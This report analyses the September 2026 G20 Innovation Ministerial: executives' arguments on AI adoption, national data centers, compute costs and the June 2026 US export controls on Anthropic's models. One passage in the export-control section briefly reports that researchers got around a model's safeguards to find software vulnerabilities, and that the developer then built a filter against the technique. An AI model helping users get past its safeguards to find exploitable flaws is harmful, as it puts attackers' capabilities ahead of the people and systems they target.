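# Technology executives at the G20 in September 2026: data centers and AI risk

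## The Chapel Hill meeting and who spoke there

Commerce and technology ministers from the world's largest economies met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 for the G20 Innovation Ministerial. The United States hosted the meeting at the Carolina Inn, a hotel on the University of North Carolina campus, and gave much of the program to executives of American AI companies. Most of the executives urged the ministers to adopt AI quickly, expand the computing capacity it runs on, and limit new rules.

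Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spoke on the second day. They agreed that no country can do without AI. Huang told the ministers that being left behind was "the single worst outcome", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia Boss Presses G20 Ministers to Build AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported, and Altman called the use of AI "non-negotiable". Both wanted many more data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, but Huang said that every country needs to build them, while Altman thought that a country could rent capacity abroad. Huang asked governments to regulate actual harm and to leave "hypothetical" harm alone. Altman was more cautious about risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* reported him saying that "worry is warranted" because it is how people anticipate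 problems.

### The G20 and its presidency

The G20, or Group of Twenty, is a forum in which the governments of major advanced and emerging economies discuss and coordinate economic policy. Its participants account for about 85% of world GDP and two-thirds of the world's population, according to the International Trade Administration's *Media Advisory* (2026). Its members include the European Union and the African Union as well as individual countries. The local television station ABC11 expected leaders from 19 countries and two global regions in Chapel Hill, and its article *G20 Innovation Ministerial brings global leaders to NC; here's what to know* (2026) gives details of the venue and schedule.

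The G20 has no permanent secretariat. The country holding its one-year presidency calls and chairs the meetings, so what the G20 discusses depends a good deal on which country that is. The United States holds the presidency in 2026. Ministers meet by subject during the year, and the heads of government meet at the end. President Trump will convene them on 14 and 15 December at his Doral resort in Miami, according to an AFP report in TechCentral.ie.

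The Trump administration said that it would use its year to return the G20 to economic growth as its "core mission", and it planned the Innovation Ministerial to fit that aim. The meeting's advertised purpose was to find policy principles that promote innovation in AI and other new technologies, and to strengthen public support for those technologies. Another host might well have planned a different meeting. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that when his country takes over the presidency in 2027, he will put AI at the top of the agenda and seek a global "compact" that would, among other things, allow independent experts to monitor AI developers.

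The meeting was also partly meant to promote American technology to the ministers attending, for commercial and strategic reasons. Chinese developers have been closing the gap with American ones, and they give away models that anyone can run. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Rozen and Whittington of Reuters that this had made the administration keener to keep the rest of the world "within the American tech ecosystem". In Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the worldwide success of American technology as an "incredibly important part of my portfolio" and the meeting as a great platform for it.

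A meeting like this can decide little in the legal sense. Ministers can agree on a statement, but only by consensus, which Lutnick called "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). A G20 statement is not a treaty. No court or agency enforces it, and national legislatures keep all the powers they had before, including the power to set up an AI regulator. In the statement itself, the ministers call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty".

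Officials can cite a non-binding text at home when they argue for or against a law, and the host can carry its wording to the leaders' summit. Before the meeting, a White House official told Singh and Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs to speak at tech-focused G20 meeting*, that the United States planned a non-binding agreement under which governments would refrain from setting up new AI regulators and would test new technologies with industry. On the second day, the ministers adopted a non-binding text, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies.

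### Two hosts and two days

Lutnick shared the hosting with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios' office advises the president, while Lutnick's department has many of the direct powers over AI. It includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. According to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026), the two offices were competing for influence over AI policy while they ran the meeting together. A White House spokesperson called this "fake news". Each man hosted one day of the meeting, and the two days had different formats.

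Kratsios led the program on Tuesday, 1 September, when the guests spoke by video. Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, spoke first. Kratsios asked him what foreign governments should and should not do, and Musk replied that new things must be "default legal as opposed to default illegal" (Axios, 2026). He said the reverse is generally true in the European Union. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, was in the room with representatives of Germany, France and Italy. Musk also warned of a significant shortage of electric power in the coming year. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials had meant to keep data centers off the agenda because the subject had become awkward before the midterm elections and Chinese officials were in the audience. The person said Kratsios brought it up with Musk anyway.

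Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke that day. Reuters' list of 27 August had named another Meta executive, Dina Powell McCormick, instead. Zuckerberg asked countries not to restrict open-weight models, which Meta releases, and complained that the company could not find enough electricians and carpenters for its data centers. Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, predicted that human-level AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. He also asked the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems, a request that contrasted with Musk's. The fourth guest was David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser who still advises Trump from outside. Sacks opposed a new AI regulator, arguing that a "thicket of laws" already applies.

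Lutnick hosted Wednesday's talks and wanted his guests there in person. "Everybody offers to come on video," he told Axios. "But come on!" He planned to interview Huang over breakfast, then Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, then Altman over lunch, and then Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir. All four were in Chapel Hill that day, according to reports. ABC11's *Policymakers, tech leaders discuss AI growth, workforce needs at G20 event* (2026) reports that Brown compared the construction of data centers to that of the railroads in the 1800s and said it was larger. Protesters marched against data centers outside the hotel.

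Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was not on either day's program; Brown spoke for the company. Amodei appears in coverage of the meeting because journalists cited things he had said elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, for example, recalled his earlier warnings about white-collar jobs, which he has since softened, and his remark in August that AI faced a crisis of public trust. The meeting could easily be confused with the smaller G7's summit in June, for which Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were on the French government's list (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026)).

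Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is not named in the speaker lists that Reuters and Axios published before the meeting or in the reports by AFP, Fortune and ABC11, so he probably did not speak there.

### Compute, gigawatts and open weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers pass huge amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Each answer to a user then requires a new calculation with the finished numbers. Compute is the capacity to train models and run them. Training a model is a large but limited job, while the work of running it grows with more users and longer tasks. This is why Altman could tell the ministers that even with "great gains in efficiency", the world would need much more infrastructure unless it wanted AI to be expensive.

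The computers are housed in data centers, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies had been building data centers to host websites and store files for decades before the current AI boom, but the discussion in Chapel Hill was about the ones that train or run AI. Builders measure large data centers in gigawatts (GW) of electric power. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data center that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity.

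The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can download the model and run it without permission. The developer cannot recall the copies to cut off a customer or stop misuse. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers pay to send requests over the internet, which the developer can refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly work this way. A government that worries about losing access therefore has a reason to prefer open weights, though it still needs computers to run them on.

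### What the speakers sell

| Speaker | Appearance | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 1 September, video | Tesla sells electric cars; SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Musk's companies also develop the Grok AI models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 1 September, video | Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram and releases open-weight models |
| Demis Hassabis | 1 September, video | Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models for Google, which sells advertising and rents out compute |
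| David Sacks | 1 September, video | Technology investor |
| Jensen Huang | 2 September, in person | Nvidia sells the chips that do most of the computing in AI data centers |
| Tom Brown | 2 September, in person | Anthropic sells access to its Claude models |
| Sam Altman | 2 September, in person | OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models |
| Alex Karp | 2 September, in person | Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments and companies |

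The AI developers share an interest in light regulation because, according to Rozen and Whittington, government requirements could cut into profits if they slow the release of new models or force changes to how products behave. The issue was pressing for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* noted that two days before Altman spoke, the European Union had classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a label that brings stricter scrutiny.

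The executives' interests differ more on data centers. Nvidia gains when anyone builds one, and gains more if twenty governments each decide they need their own. OpenAI earns money when people use its models, wherever the computers are, so a country that rents computing capacity is as good a customer as one that builds it. Meta's request about open weights protects its own releases. Musk, who told the ministers to worry about electricity, said his company was building power generation to go with its data centers. In each case the advice fits the business. The advice may still be right, and Huang may know more than almost anyone in the room about what a national data center can do, but these commercial interests are a reason to want evidence from people who don't share them.

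One sum that Huang mentioned caused some confusion in the press. Huang told Lutnick that "we're going to invest close to $1 trillion" in American infrastructure this year, and The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* took him to mean Nvidia. That is hard to believe, since a trillion dollars is well above Nvidia's yearly revenue. In the longer quotation that ABC11 printed, Huang had just been talking about jobs in chip plants, computer plants and "AI factories", so he was almost certainly speaking of the whole industry, including the customers who buy his chips. (Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, as Nvidia announced, while a committee of directors continued to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him.)

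The executives also had reason to stay on good terms with their interviewer. In June the administration had placed temporary controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, showing the companies that it could restrict their products. Lutnick told Axios that this was a one-off and that he did not expect the government to intervene more heavily in future. OpenAI was close to releasing a new model, Astra, which it had rated "critical" on its own scale of cyber capability, and the administration had just reviewed it. Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Companies can decline such a review, but he said that OpenAI "of course did it."

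## Huang's case that AI is national infrastructure

Huang's advice to the ministers depended on a comparison. AI, he told them, is "infrastructure, just as it's water, roads, electricity, the internet", and every country "needs to build infrastructure so that you can support your own local economy", as Asharq Al-Awsat quoted him. He said this in conversation with Lutnick and did not lay it out in steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

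1. AI is an input to every industry, as water, roads, electricity and the internet are.
2. Countries provide inputs of that kind at home.
3. So every country needs to build AI infrastructure.
4. The worst outcome for a country is to be left behind.

Huang's conclusion depends on a premise he left unstated, that countries provide such inputs at home. Oil is also an input to nearly every industry, but Japan became one of the world's largest economies while importing almost all of its oil.

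Whether a country has to provide something at home depends largely on how easily it can be transported. Roads can't be imported, and water is too heavy and too cheap to ship far. Italy buys roughly a sixth of its electricity from its neighbors, but it still needs its own wires to deliver the power. Internet cables and phone masts have to be near the people who use them, but the servers behind a search engine or a video site can be almost anywhere, and most countries rely on foreign ones. An AI model's answers travel over the same cables, and sending them costs very little compared with computing them. In this respect an AI data center is more like a distant server than a local mast. Altman concluded that a country could rent its compute abroad.

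Huang's warning about being left behind has a similar gap, because it is about using AI rather than owning data centers. He described the worst outcome as "you don't take advantage of it". A country can use AI heavily without owning a data center, and it can also build one that stands half idle. In the fullest published account of the talk, the Chinese-language *黄仁勋G20布道“AI经济学”* (2026) from the financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press), Huang says the most important thing is for every country to spread AI and apply it in its own industries. The fear of falling behind is a good reason to adopt AI, but it is a reason to build data centers only if adoption depends on having the computers nearby.

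### The earlier argument for sovereign AI

Huang had also argued since at least February 2024 that countries should have computers within their borders so that they control their own AI. That month, he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence", according to Nvidia's account of the event. This idea is usually called sovereign AI, which means AI capacity that a country owns or controls so that others cannot cut it off.

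In Dubai, Huang's case was mostly about culture. He said a model trained on a country's own language and records "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". His host, the Emirati AI minister Omar Al Olama, agreed and said this was why the United Arab Emirates was developing language models and gathering compute. When Al Olama asked what he would do as the leader of a developing country, Huang stressed infrastructure and said he would begin by putting the national language and data into a large language model. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said. Huang had already taken his message to leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam over the previous six months.

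The comparison with utilities became more prominent later. After Huang visited Washington and China in 2025, Nvidia summarized his message on its blog, saying AI had become a fundamental resource like energy, water and the internet. In Chapel Hill he talked mainly about the economy, saying data centers would provide "digital intellectual capacity" for a country's researchers, students, industries and startups.

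Huang kept part of the older argument. Cailian Press reports that he said no country or company can outsource all of its intelligence. He expected AI to reach roughly human-level generality within a few years, but thought even a very capable model would need its user to supply the context, goals, knowledge and access rights for a particular business. That seems right, but it supports controlling one's data and applications, and a hospital system or tax office can do much of that on rented machines.

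The stronger argument for ownership is that a foreign supplier, or its government, might stop the service. The American controls on Anthropic's models in June make this a practical concern. A national data center reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because nearly every country would have to import the chips, and import more a few years later.

### Whether data centers are infrastructure

Economists have no single definition of infrastructure, but they usually mean large, long-lived facilities that many users share as an input to other activities. In the 2012 book *Infrastructure*, the legal scholar Brett Frischmann focuses mainly on how people use a facility. In his account, many people can use it at once, they want it for what it lets them do, and they do very different things with it. Economics textbooks tend to add that such facilities benefit people who do not pay for them, and that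 a single supplier can often serve a whole area most cheaply. These features are the usual reasons for a government to build something itself or to regulate whoever does.

Like other infrastructure, AI data centers serve many purposes. The same chips can help design a drug, answer a customer's complaint or write software. Huang told Lutnick that people learned to price energy by the kilowatt-hour and now price intelligence by the token, a fragment of text that AI companies use as a unit to measure and bill for their models' work. Electricity is a better comparison than roads because users consume compute much as they consume electricity. A chip that is busy with one request is unavailable for another, while an uncrowded road can take another car at almost no cost.

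Spillovers are benefits that reach people who have not paid for them. A new road raises the value of shops along it, and the road's owner cannot easily charge for that. AI probably has large spillovers. For example, a scientist who uses a model to find a treatment helps patients who never paid for the model. But these benefits arise mostly where people use the model or where its results spread, and only partly where the computers are. The data center's neighbors may get construction work and tax revenue, and local universities may get easier access to compute. These gains are real but much smaller than the economy-wide ones Huang had in mind.

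A natural monopoly exists when one supplier can serve a market more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the standard example, since a second set under the same street would be mostly waste. AI data centers do not fit this definition well, because many companies own them and compete for the same customers, often across borders. Training the most advanced models comes closer, because the developer pays a huge cost once and can then serve the whole world. But that would favor a few very large suppliers worldwide, which is a reason against twenty countries each repeating the work.

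AI is infrastructure in the sense that almost everyone may come to need it, but the usual economic case for public construction is weaker than it is for roads and water systems. Governments build those partly because private companies would build too few or charge too much. Private companies are building AI data centers very quickly, so a government that wants its citizens to have AI may do better to spend on connections, training and access for public researchers. The case for publicly funded data centers is stronger in countries that private builders avoid, and for computing that a state does not want to send abroad, such as military work.

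### How long the chips last

The comparison with roads and grids is weakest on lifespan. Large cloud companies have generally assumed in their accounts that a server lasts five or six years, while the US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes about 45 years for highways and power lines. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued late that year that even these estimates were too long, given that Nvidia replaces its products every two or three years.

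If an asset loses value evenly over its life, a server that lasts five years loses 20% of its purchase price each year, and a road that lasts 45 years loses a little over 2%. Keeping a data center current for the life of the road would require nine sets of servers. The building, the cooling and especially the grid connection last much longer than the servers, and they most resemble ordinary infrastructure.

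An old chip still works after a new one appears, but its value depends on what else is scarce. When chips are in short supply, customers will pay for old ones, and owners can keep them running on less demanding work for years. Owners have a reason to replace them early when electric power is the limit, because newer chips do more calculation with the same power. Tom Brown of Anthropic told the ministers that the industry was short of both electricity and labor, according to 新浪网 (Sina), *黄仁勋G20放话* (2026). Both pressures are therefore at work now, and five years is a reasonable guess for a chip's useful life, though it could be much shorter or longer.

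Huang has openly acknowledged that AI hardware can become obsolete. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2025, he joked that once its new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would take the previous generation even for free. In Chapel Hill, he warned the ministers that AI investment is expensive and that compute should not be too specialized, or a change in the models would make it obsolete. As Cailian Press pointed out, this was also a sales pitch, because Nvidia sells general-purpose AI chips and some of its rivals sell more specialized ones. The advice is still sensible, but it concerns a risk that infrastructure such as a water main does not carry.

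Because AI chips have short lives, a country that buys them late can catch up more easily than one that failed to build railways in the 1850s and then lacked them for decades. If it waits three years, it will get better chips for its money, and it can rent chips in the meantime. But waiting also means that its engineers do not gain experience, others take good sites with grid connections, and suppliers may ration chips when demand is high. Still, its rivals will not have a 40-year stock of working equipment, because most of their chips will need replacing too.

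### The five layers and the choice among them

Huang did not tell every country to do everything. He described the AI industry as a cake with five layers, each resting on the one below:

- Energy, meaning the power plants and grids that supply the electricity.
- Chips, which do the calculations.
- Infrastructure, mainly data centers.
- Models, such as those behind ChatGPT.
- Applications, the products that put a model to use in a hospital, a factory or an office.

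Huang had used the cake image for months, and its layers varied slightly between talks. At Davos in January 2026, the third layer was cloud services (Digital Watch, *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA*). At Nvidia's conference that spring, he began with "land, power, and shell", where the shell is the empty building, and put infrastructure before chips (the full keynote is in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026)). These differences hardly affect his argument, but they suggest that the cake is a way to explain the industry rather than a careful classification.

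Huang told the ministers that each country must decide which layer to invest in. It does not have to win in every field or even develop every field. This is close to the economic idea of comparative advantage, in which a country gains by concentrating on what it does relatively well and trading for the rest. South Korea already makes memory chips that AI computers need. France has plenty of nuclear power and a well-known model developer, Mistral. Very few countries could make advanced processors at any price, but every country can work on applications, because people there already know the local hospitals, farms and courts.

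This advice seems to conflict with the claim that every country needs to build, since a country that can choose its layers could leave out the data centers. Cailian Press understood Huang to mean that a country need not lead in most layers but should have at least enough domestic infrastructure and enough ability to apply AI. That reading makes his position consistent, but it doesn't define "enough", which could mean one modest site for government and university work or several gigawatts. The published accounts give no figure from Huang for a typical country.

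### What a gigawatt costs

Huang told Lutnick that building one gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to $60 billion. He compared this with a chip factory, for which $25 billion used to seem a huge sum. He had given the same figure to a conference audience in May 2025, saying that "each gigawatt's about, you know, $50-$60 billion" (Milken Institute, 2025).

The figure for the world total is less firm. Cailian Press paraphrased Huang as expecting the industry to build about 100 GW between now and the end of the decade. Sixteen months earlier, at the Milken conference, he had said only that he would not be surprised by tens of gigawatts over about ten years. Either his expectations rose very quickly or the two figures cover different things.

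Multiplying the two figures gives the cost of the whole program:

100 GW × $50–60 billion per GW = $5–6 trillion

That is about 4% or 5% of what the world economy produces in a year. It is also more than Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast in November 2025, when she told analysts to expect $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure spending by 2030, as Fortune (2025) reported. At $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 50 to 80 GW. In early 2026, Huang referred to far larger estimates of $85 trillion over 15 years, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says AI boom is fueling the 'largest' infrastructure buildout* (2026). That averages $5.7 trillion a year, about the cost of the entire 100 GW. Because these forecasts differ so much, a finance ministry should not plan around any one of them.

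The price per gigawatt is more useful to a minister, and its significance depends on the size of the country. The table uses approximate output for 2025.

| Economy | Yearly output | One gigawatt as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $31 trillion | 0.16–0.19% |
| Germany | $5 trillion | 1.0–1.2% |
| South Africa | $430 billion | 12–14% |

A one-gigawatt data center is a large private project in the United States, but it would cost South Africa, the smallest national economy in the G20, about an eighth of its yearly output. South Africa could instead build a tenth of a gigawatt, which at the same unit price would cost 1.2% to 1.4% of yearly output. That would be a large but possible expense for a useful national facility, though it could not compete with the largest American sites.

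Chips also need replacing every few years, which adds to the cost. On an earnings call in August 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's part of a gigawatt data center came to about $35 billion. If that equipment lasts five years, replacing it costs $7 billion a year, or about 1.6% of South Africa's annual output, excluding electricity. South Africa would be importing the equipment, so the $35 billion would also leave the country. According to Sina, Huang called AI the great equalizer in Chapel Hill. Cheap access to models might well have that effect, but owning gigawatt data centers would not at these prices. His remark in Dubai that a developing country would not find AI infrastructure very costly can only apply to something much smaller.

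The same arithmetic suggests that Huang's "close to $1 trillion" of American investment this year is a figure for the whole industry. The Standard attributed the sum to Nvidia, as did the television channel 東森美洲電視 (ETTV America) in *黃仁勳G20談AI基建 稱輝達今年投資近兆美元*. Sina put the sum in quotation marks but not the word "Nvidia", so a reporter may have added the company's name.

Nvidia's own plans were far smaller. In April 2025 the company said it would produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years through manufacturing partners (Fortune, 2025). That averages at most $125 billion a year, and it is the value of the goods produced, not the amount Nvidia invests. A month earlier, Huang had spoken of spending around half a trillion dollars on electronics over four years, with several hundred billion of it made in America (Reuters, *Nvidia to invest billions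 in US chip production over four years*). Nvidia's data center sales were $89 billion in the latest quarter before the meeting, according to an article on Webull. At that rate, annual sales would be $356 billion, so the company would have to invest nearly three times its data center revenue to reach the larger figure.

A trillion dollars is plausible for the whole industry. Huang said in 2025 that the four largest cloud companies had doubled their capital spending in two years, to $600 billion, according to Longport. Spending the $5 trillion to $6 trillion evenly from now to the end of 2030 would take $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year worldwide. Close to $1 trillion for the United States in 2026 is high but consistent with these figures, especially if Huang was including power plants and chip factories. The industry reading also fits his words "this year", which would have to be a mistake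 if he meant several years of spending by Nvidia.

### Nvidia's interest in the advice

Nvidia stands to gain when a country follows Huang's advice. By his own estimate, the company would receive about $35 billion of the $50 billion to $60 billion that a gigawatt costs, or 58% to 70%. Its data center sales in that latest quarter were up 117% on the year before, and Kress pointed to sovereign customers when she discussed the results. Lutnick was a sympathetic interviewer, since President Trump had set up the American AI Exports Program in 2025 to promote American chips, cloud services and models abroad.

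Still, electric companies profited when towns installed electric light, and the towns were right to install it. The ministers could check much of Huang's argument for themselves, including whether AI is useful in many industries, what a gigawatt costs, and how soon the chips lose their value. His financial interest matters more where they had to take his word, as with the forecast of 100 GW or the claim that no outcome is worse than falling behind. That claim also depends on how bad the harms from AI might be, and Huang wanted governments' rules to leave out harms that have not yet happened.

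Nvidia has at least two reasons to prefer that countries build their own data centers rather than rent compute, even though the companies that rent it out also have to buy chips. First, a large cloud company can keep its chips busy around the clock by serving customers in many time zones, while a national data center may be partly idle at night and on weekends. Twenty separate national systems would therefore probably need more chips to do the same work. Second, some of the largest cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips to reduce what they spend on Nvidia's. Few governments could do that, so a government that owns its compute is likely to be a more dependable Nvidia customer than the cloud company it would otherwise have rented from.

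## Altman's case that countries may build or rent

Sam Altman told the ministers that every country has to use AI but can decide whether to have data centers. He expected some governments to build them and others to rent capacity from third parties because they did not want data centers in their country. He was fine with either choice, according to the AFP report in Noovo Info's *Les patrons américains de l'IA défendent une technologie incontournable au G20* (2026).

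Altman's position is easier to defend than Huang's advice that every country build, because it does not assume that a country must provide at home whatever its industries depend on. But it does assume that suppliers abroad will keep renting out capacity at a tolerable price, and that no government will stop them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman called for far more data centers worldwide so that AI would not become a "highly priced model". Any one country can safely decide to rent, but if every country rented and nobody built, rents would rise until many could not pay them.

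Altman has sounded closer to Huang in the past. In late 2025 he argued that a "strategic national reserve of computing power" made sense for governments, according to Energy Daily, and said that a shortage of compute was already forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit their products. The two positions are compatible if a country keeps the reserve for emergencies and rents for everyday use. OpenAI also has a program that helps governments get data centers built at home, so it can earn money whether countries build or rent.

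### The comparison with electricity

To show that using AI is "non-negotiable", Altman compared a country that refuses it now with one that refused electricity a century ago. The argument has three steps:

1. A country that refused electricity a century ago would have become much poorer than its neighbors.
2. AI will be about as valuable as electricity.
3. So a country that refuses AI will become much poorer than its neighbors.

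Few would dispute the first step. The second is a plausible forecast, but no G20 government is proposing to refuse AI. The ministers have to decide which uses to encourage, how fast, and on whose computers, and the comparison helps little with that.

The history of electricity also suggests that a short delay need not do much harm. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that American factories got most of the productivity gains only in the 1920s, after their owners had redesigned buildings and work around electric motors. A factory owner who waited a few years at the start lost little. AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, so the period in which a country can safely wait is probably shorter. Still, learning to use electricity was what took so long, which lends some support to Altman's emphasis on use over ownership.

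Altman also drew on electricity when he told the ministers that OpenAI wanted to respect their sovereignty even when it disliked how they used its models: "I don't like everything that people do with electricity either" (Gizmodo has the longer quotation). But a power company cannot tell what its customers use electricity for, whereas OpenAI's computers process every request, and the company can refuse some requests or close a customer's account. Altman said in the same answer that OpenAI would keep enough constraints on its system to avoid catastrophic risks. There may be good reasons for those constraints, but they mean that a country renting access to a model accepts conditions that no electricity exporter could impose.

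Countries that import electricity worry about who supplies it. In February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian-run grid, at considerable expense, so that Moscow could not use it against them. They still import power from countries including Finland, Sweden and Poland. A government that followed Altman's advice carefully would likewise import AI, but choose its suppliers and make sure it could change them.

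### Between owning everything and owning nothing

"Build or rent" is a choice about computers. A country also depends on whoever holds the model's weights, and it can be independent in one respect without being independent in the other. The main arrangements are these:

| Arrangement | Who owns the computers | Who holds the weights | What happens if the foreign supplier stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | The country's government or companies | The same owners, using a domestic or open-weight model | AI keeps running until the chips need replacing |
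| A foreign company's data center on home soil | The foreign company | Usually a foreign company | Service stops, though the building and grid connection remain |
| Rented compute running an open-weight model | A cloud company | The customer | The customer moves the model to other computers |
| Access to a foreign company's model | The developer or a cloud company | The developer | The customer switches to a different model |

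A foreign company's data center is not national capacity, because the company decides who uses the chips even though the host country's courts have authority over the building. Many Asian governments have courted such projects with tax breaks, cheap land and easy access to power and water, according to Fortune (2026), and Microsoft and Amazon have pledged billions of dollars. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, warned in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note on European dependence, that new French data centers would not solve the problem of data sovereignty if most of their compute went to American technology companies.

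A country that rents compute can still be fairly independent if it runs an open-weight model, because it has a copy of the weights and can take it to another provider. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and moving is hard if many customers need new computers in the same week.

### When owning is cheaper

The cost of an owned chip depends mostly on how busy it is, because the owner pays for it whether or not anyone is using it:

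cost per hour of use = purchase price ÷ (hours of life × share of time in use) + running cost per hour of use

Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts, lasts five years (43,800 hours), and costs $0.50 per hour of use to run. Suppose also that a cloud company rents out a similar chip for $4 an hour and charges only for the hours used. One gigawatt then supports 500,000 chips, and at the lower of Huang's two prices, $50 billion, each chip costs $100,000, including its share of the servers and the building.

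The purchase price comes to $2.28 for each hour of the chip's life ($100,000 ÷ 43,800). Owning costs the same as renting when

$2.28 ÷ share of time in use + $0.50 = $4

which gives a share of $2.28 ÷ $3.50, or about 65%. Above that, owning is cheaper.

| Share of time in use | Owned chip, cost per hour of use | Rented chip |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3.04 | $4.00 |
| 65% | $4.01 | $4.00 |
| 50% | $5.07 | $4.00 |
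| 30% | $8.11 | $4.00 |

A ministry whose staff use AI for 50 of the 168 hours in a week would be at the bottom of the table, paying twice the rent. A national laboratory that trains models day and night would be near the top.

The 65% threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 51% if the rent is $5 an hour and rises to 91% if the rent is $3. If the buyer borrows the purchase price at 5% interest and repays it steadily, the threshold rises to about 73%. If the chips last only three years, owning them costs more than $4 an hour even when they are never idle. But the example slightly overstates the cost of owning, because it writes off the building in five years along with the chips.

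The comparison also depends on the type of rental contract. A customer who reserves chips for several years usually gets a lower hourly price but must pay for idle hours, and so loses the main advantage of renting. At a reserved price of $3 an hour, the owned chip in this example would be cheaper at any level of use.

A government can build for some of its needs and rent for others. Chips that handle its steady work will be busy nearly all the time, but extra chips bought for peak hours will sit idle the rest of the time, so the cheapest plan is often to own enough for the steady work and rent the rest. It can also sell its idle hours, but then it takes on the difficulties of running a small cloud company.

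The choice between building and renting does not always depend on cost. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent computers until 2029, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). At Huang's prices, that $15 billion a year would build a quarter of a gigawatt or slightly more annually. Anthropic surely keeps its chips busy enough to justify owning them. But it was so short of capacity that in March it had tightened the limits on paying users at peak hours, and the xAI computers already existed.

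The formula also leaves out security. Suppose a country owns a tenth of a gigawatt, or 50,000 chips, and uses them half the time. Owning them costs $1.07 more than renting for each hour a chip is used, or about $230 million a year. That might be a reasonable price for insurance against losing access to AI, if owning the chips actually provides it.

### The June 2026 export controls

The United States provided a test of this in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the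 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). It also trained a filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Foreign organizations had to wait longer for Mythos. Some American organizations regained it from 26 June, but on 1 July a European Commission spokesperson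 was still looking forward to talks about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, Axios noted.

The owner of a data center in France or Canada would still have lost access to Fable, because Anthropic held the weights. Even a licensed copy on the owner's machines would have raised legal problems, because the order required a license for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

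Customers could have kept running open-weight or domestic models on rented computers as well as in an owned data center, since the order did not affect cloud services in general. Owning a data center would therefore not have preserved anything that customers lost in this case. The French council similarly thought that computers on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but could not prevent a cut-off of American services.

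Having a second supplier was more useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, and AI Frontiers judged it comparable to Fable and expected little short-term damage to Europe outside cyberdefense. According to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does, and American export controls cannot restrict them. A company that had already tested a replacement could have switched over the weekend, while one that had built its products around Fable's particular strengths would have faced more disruption that June.

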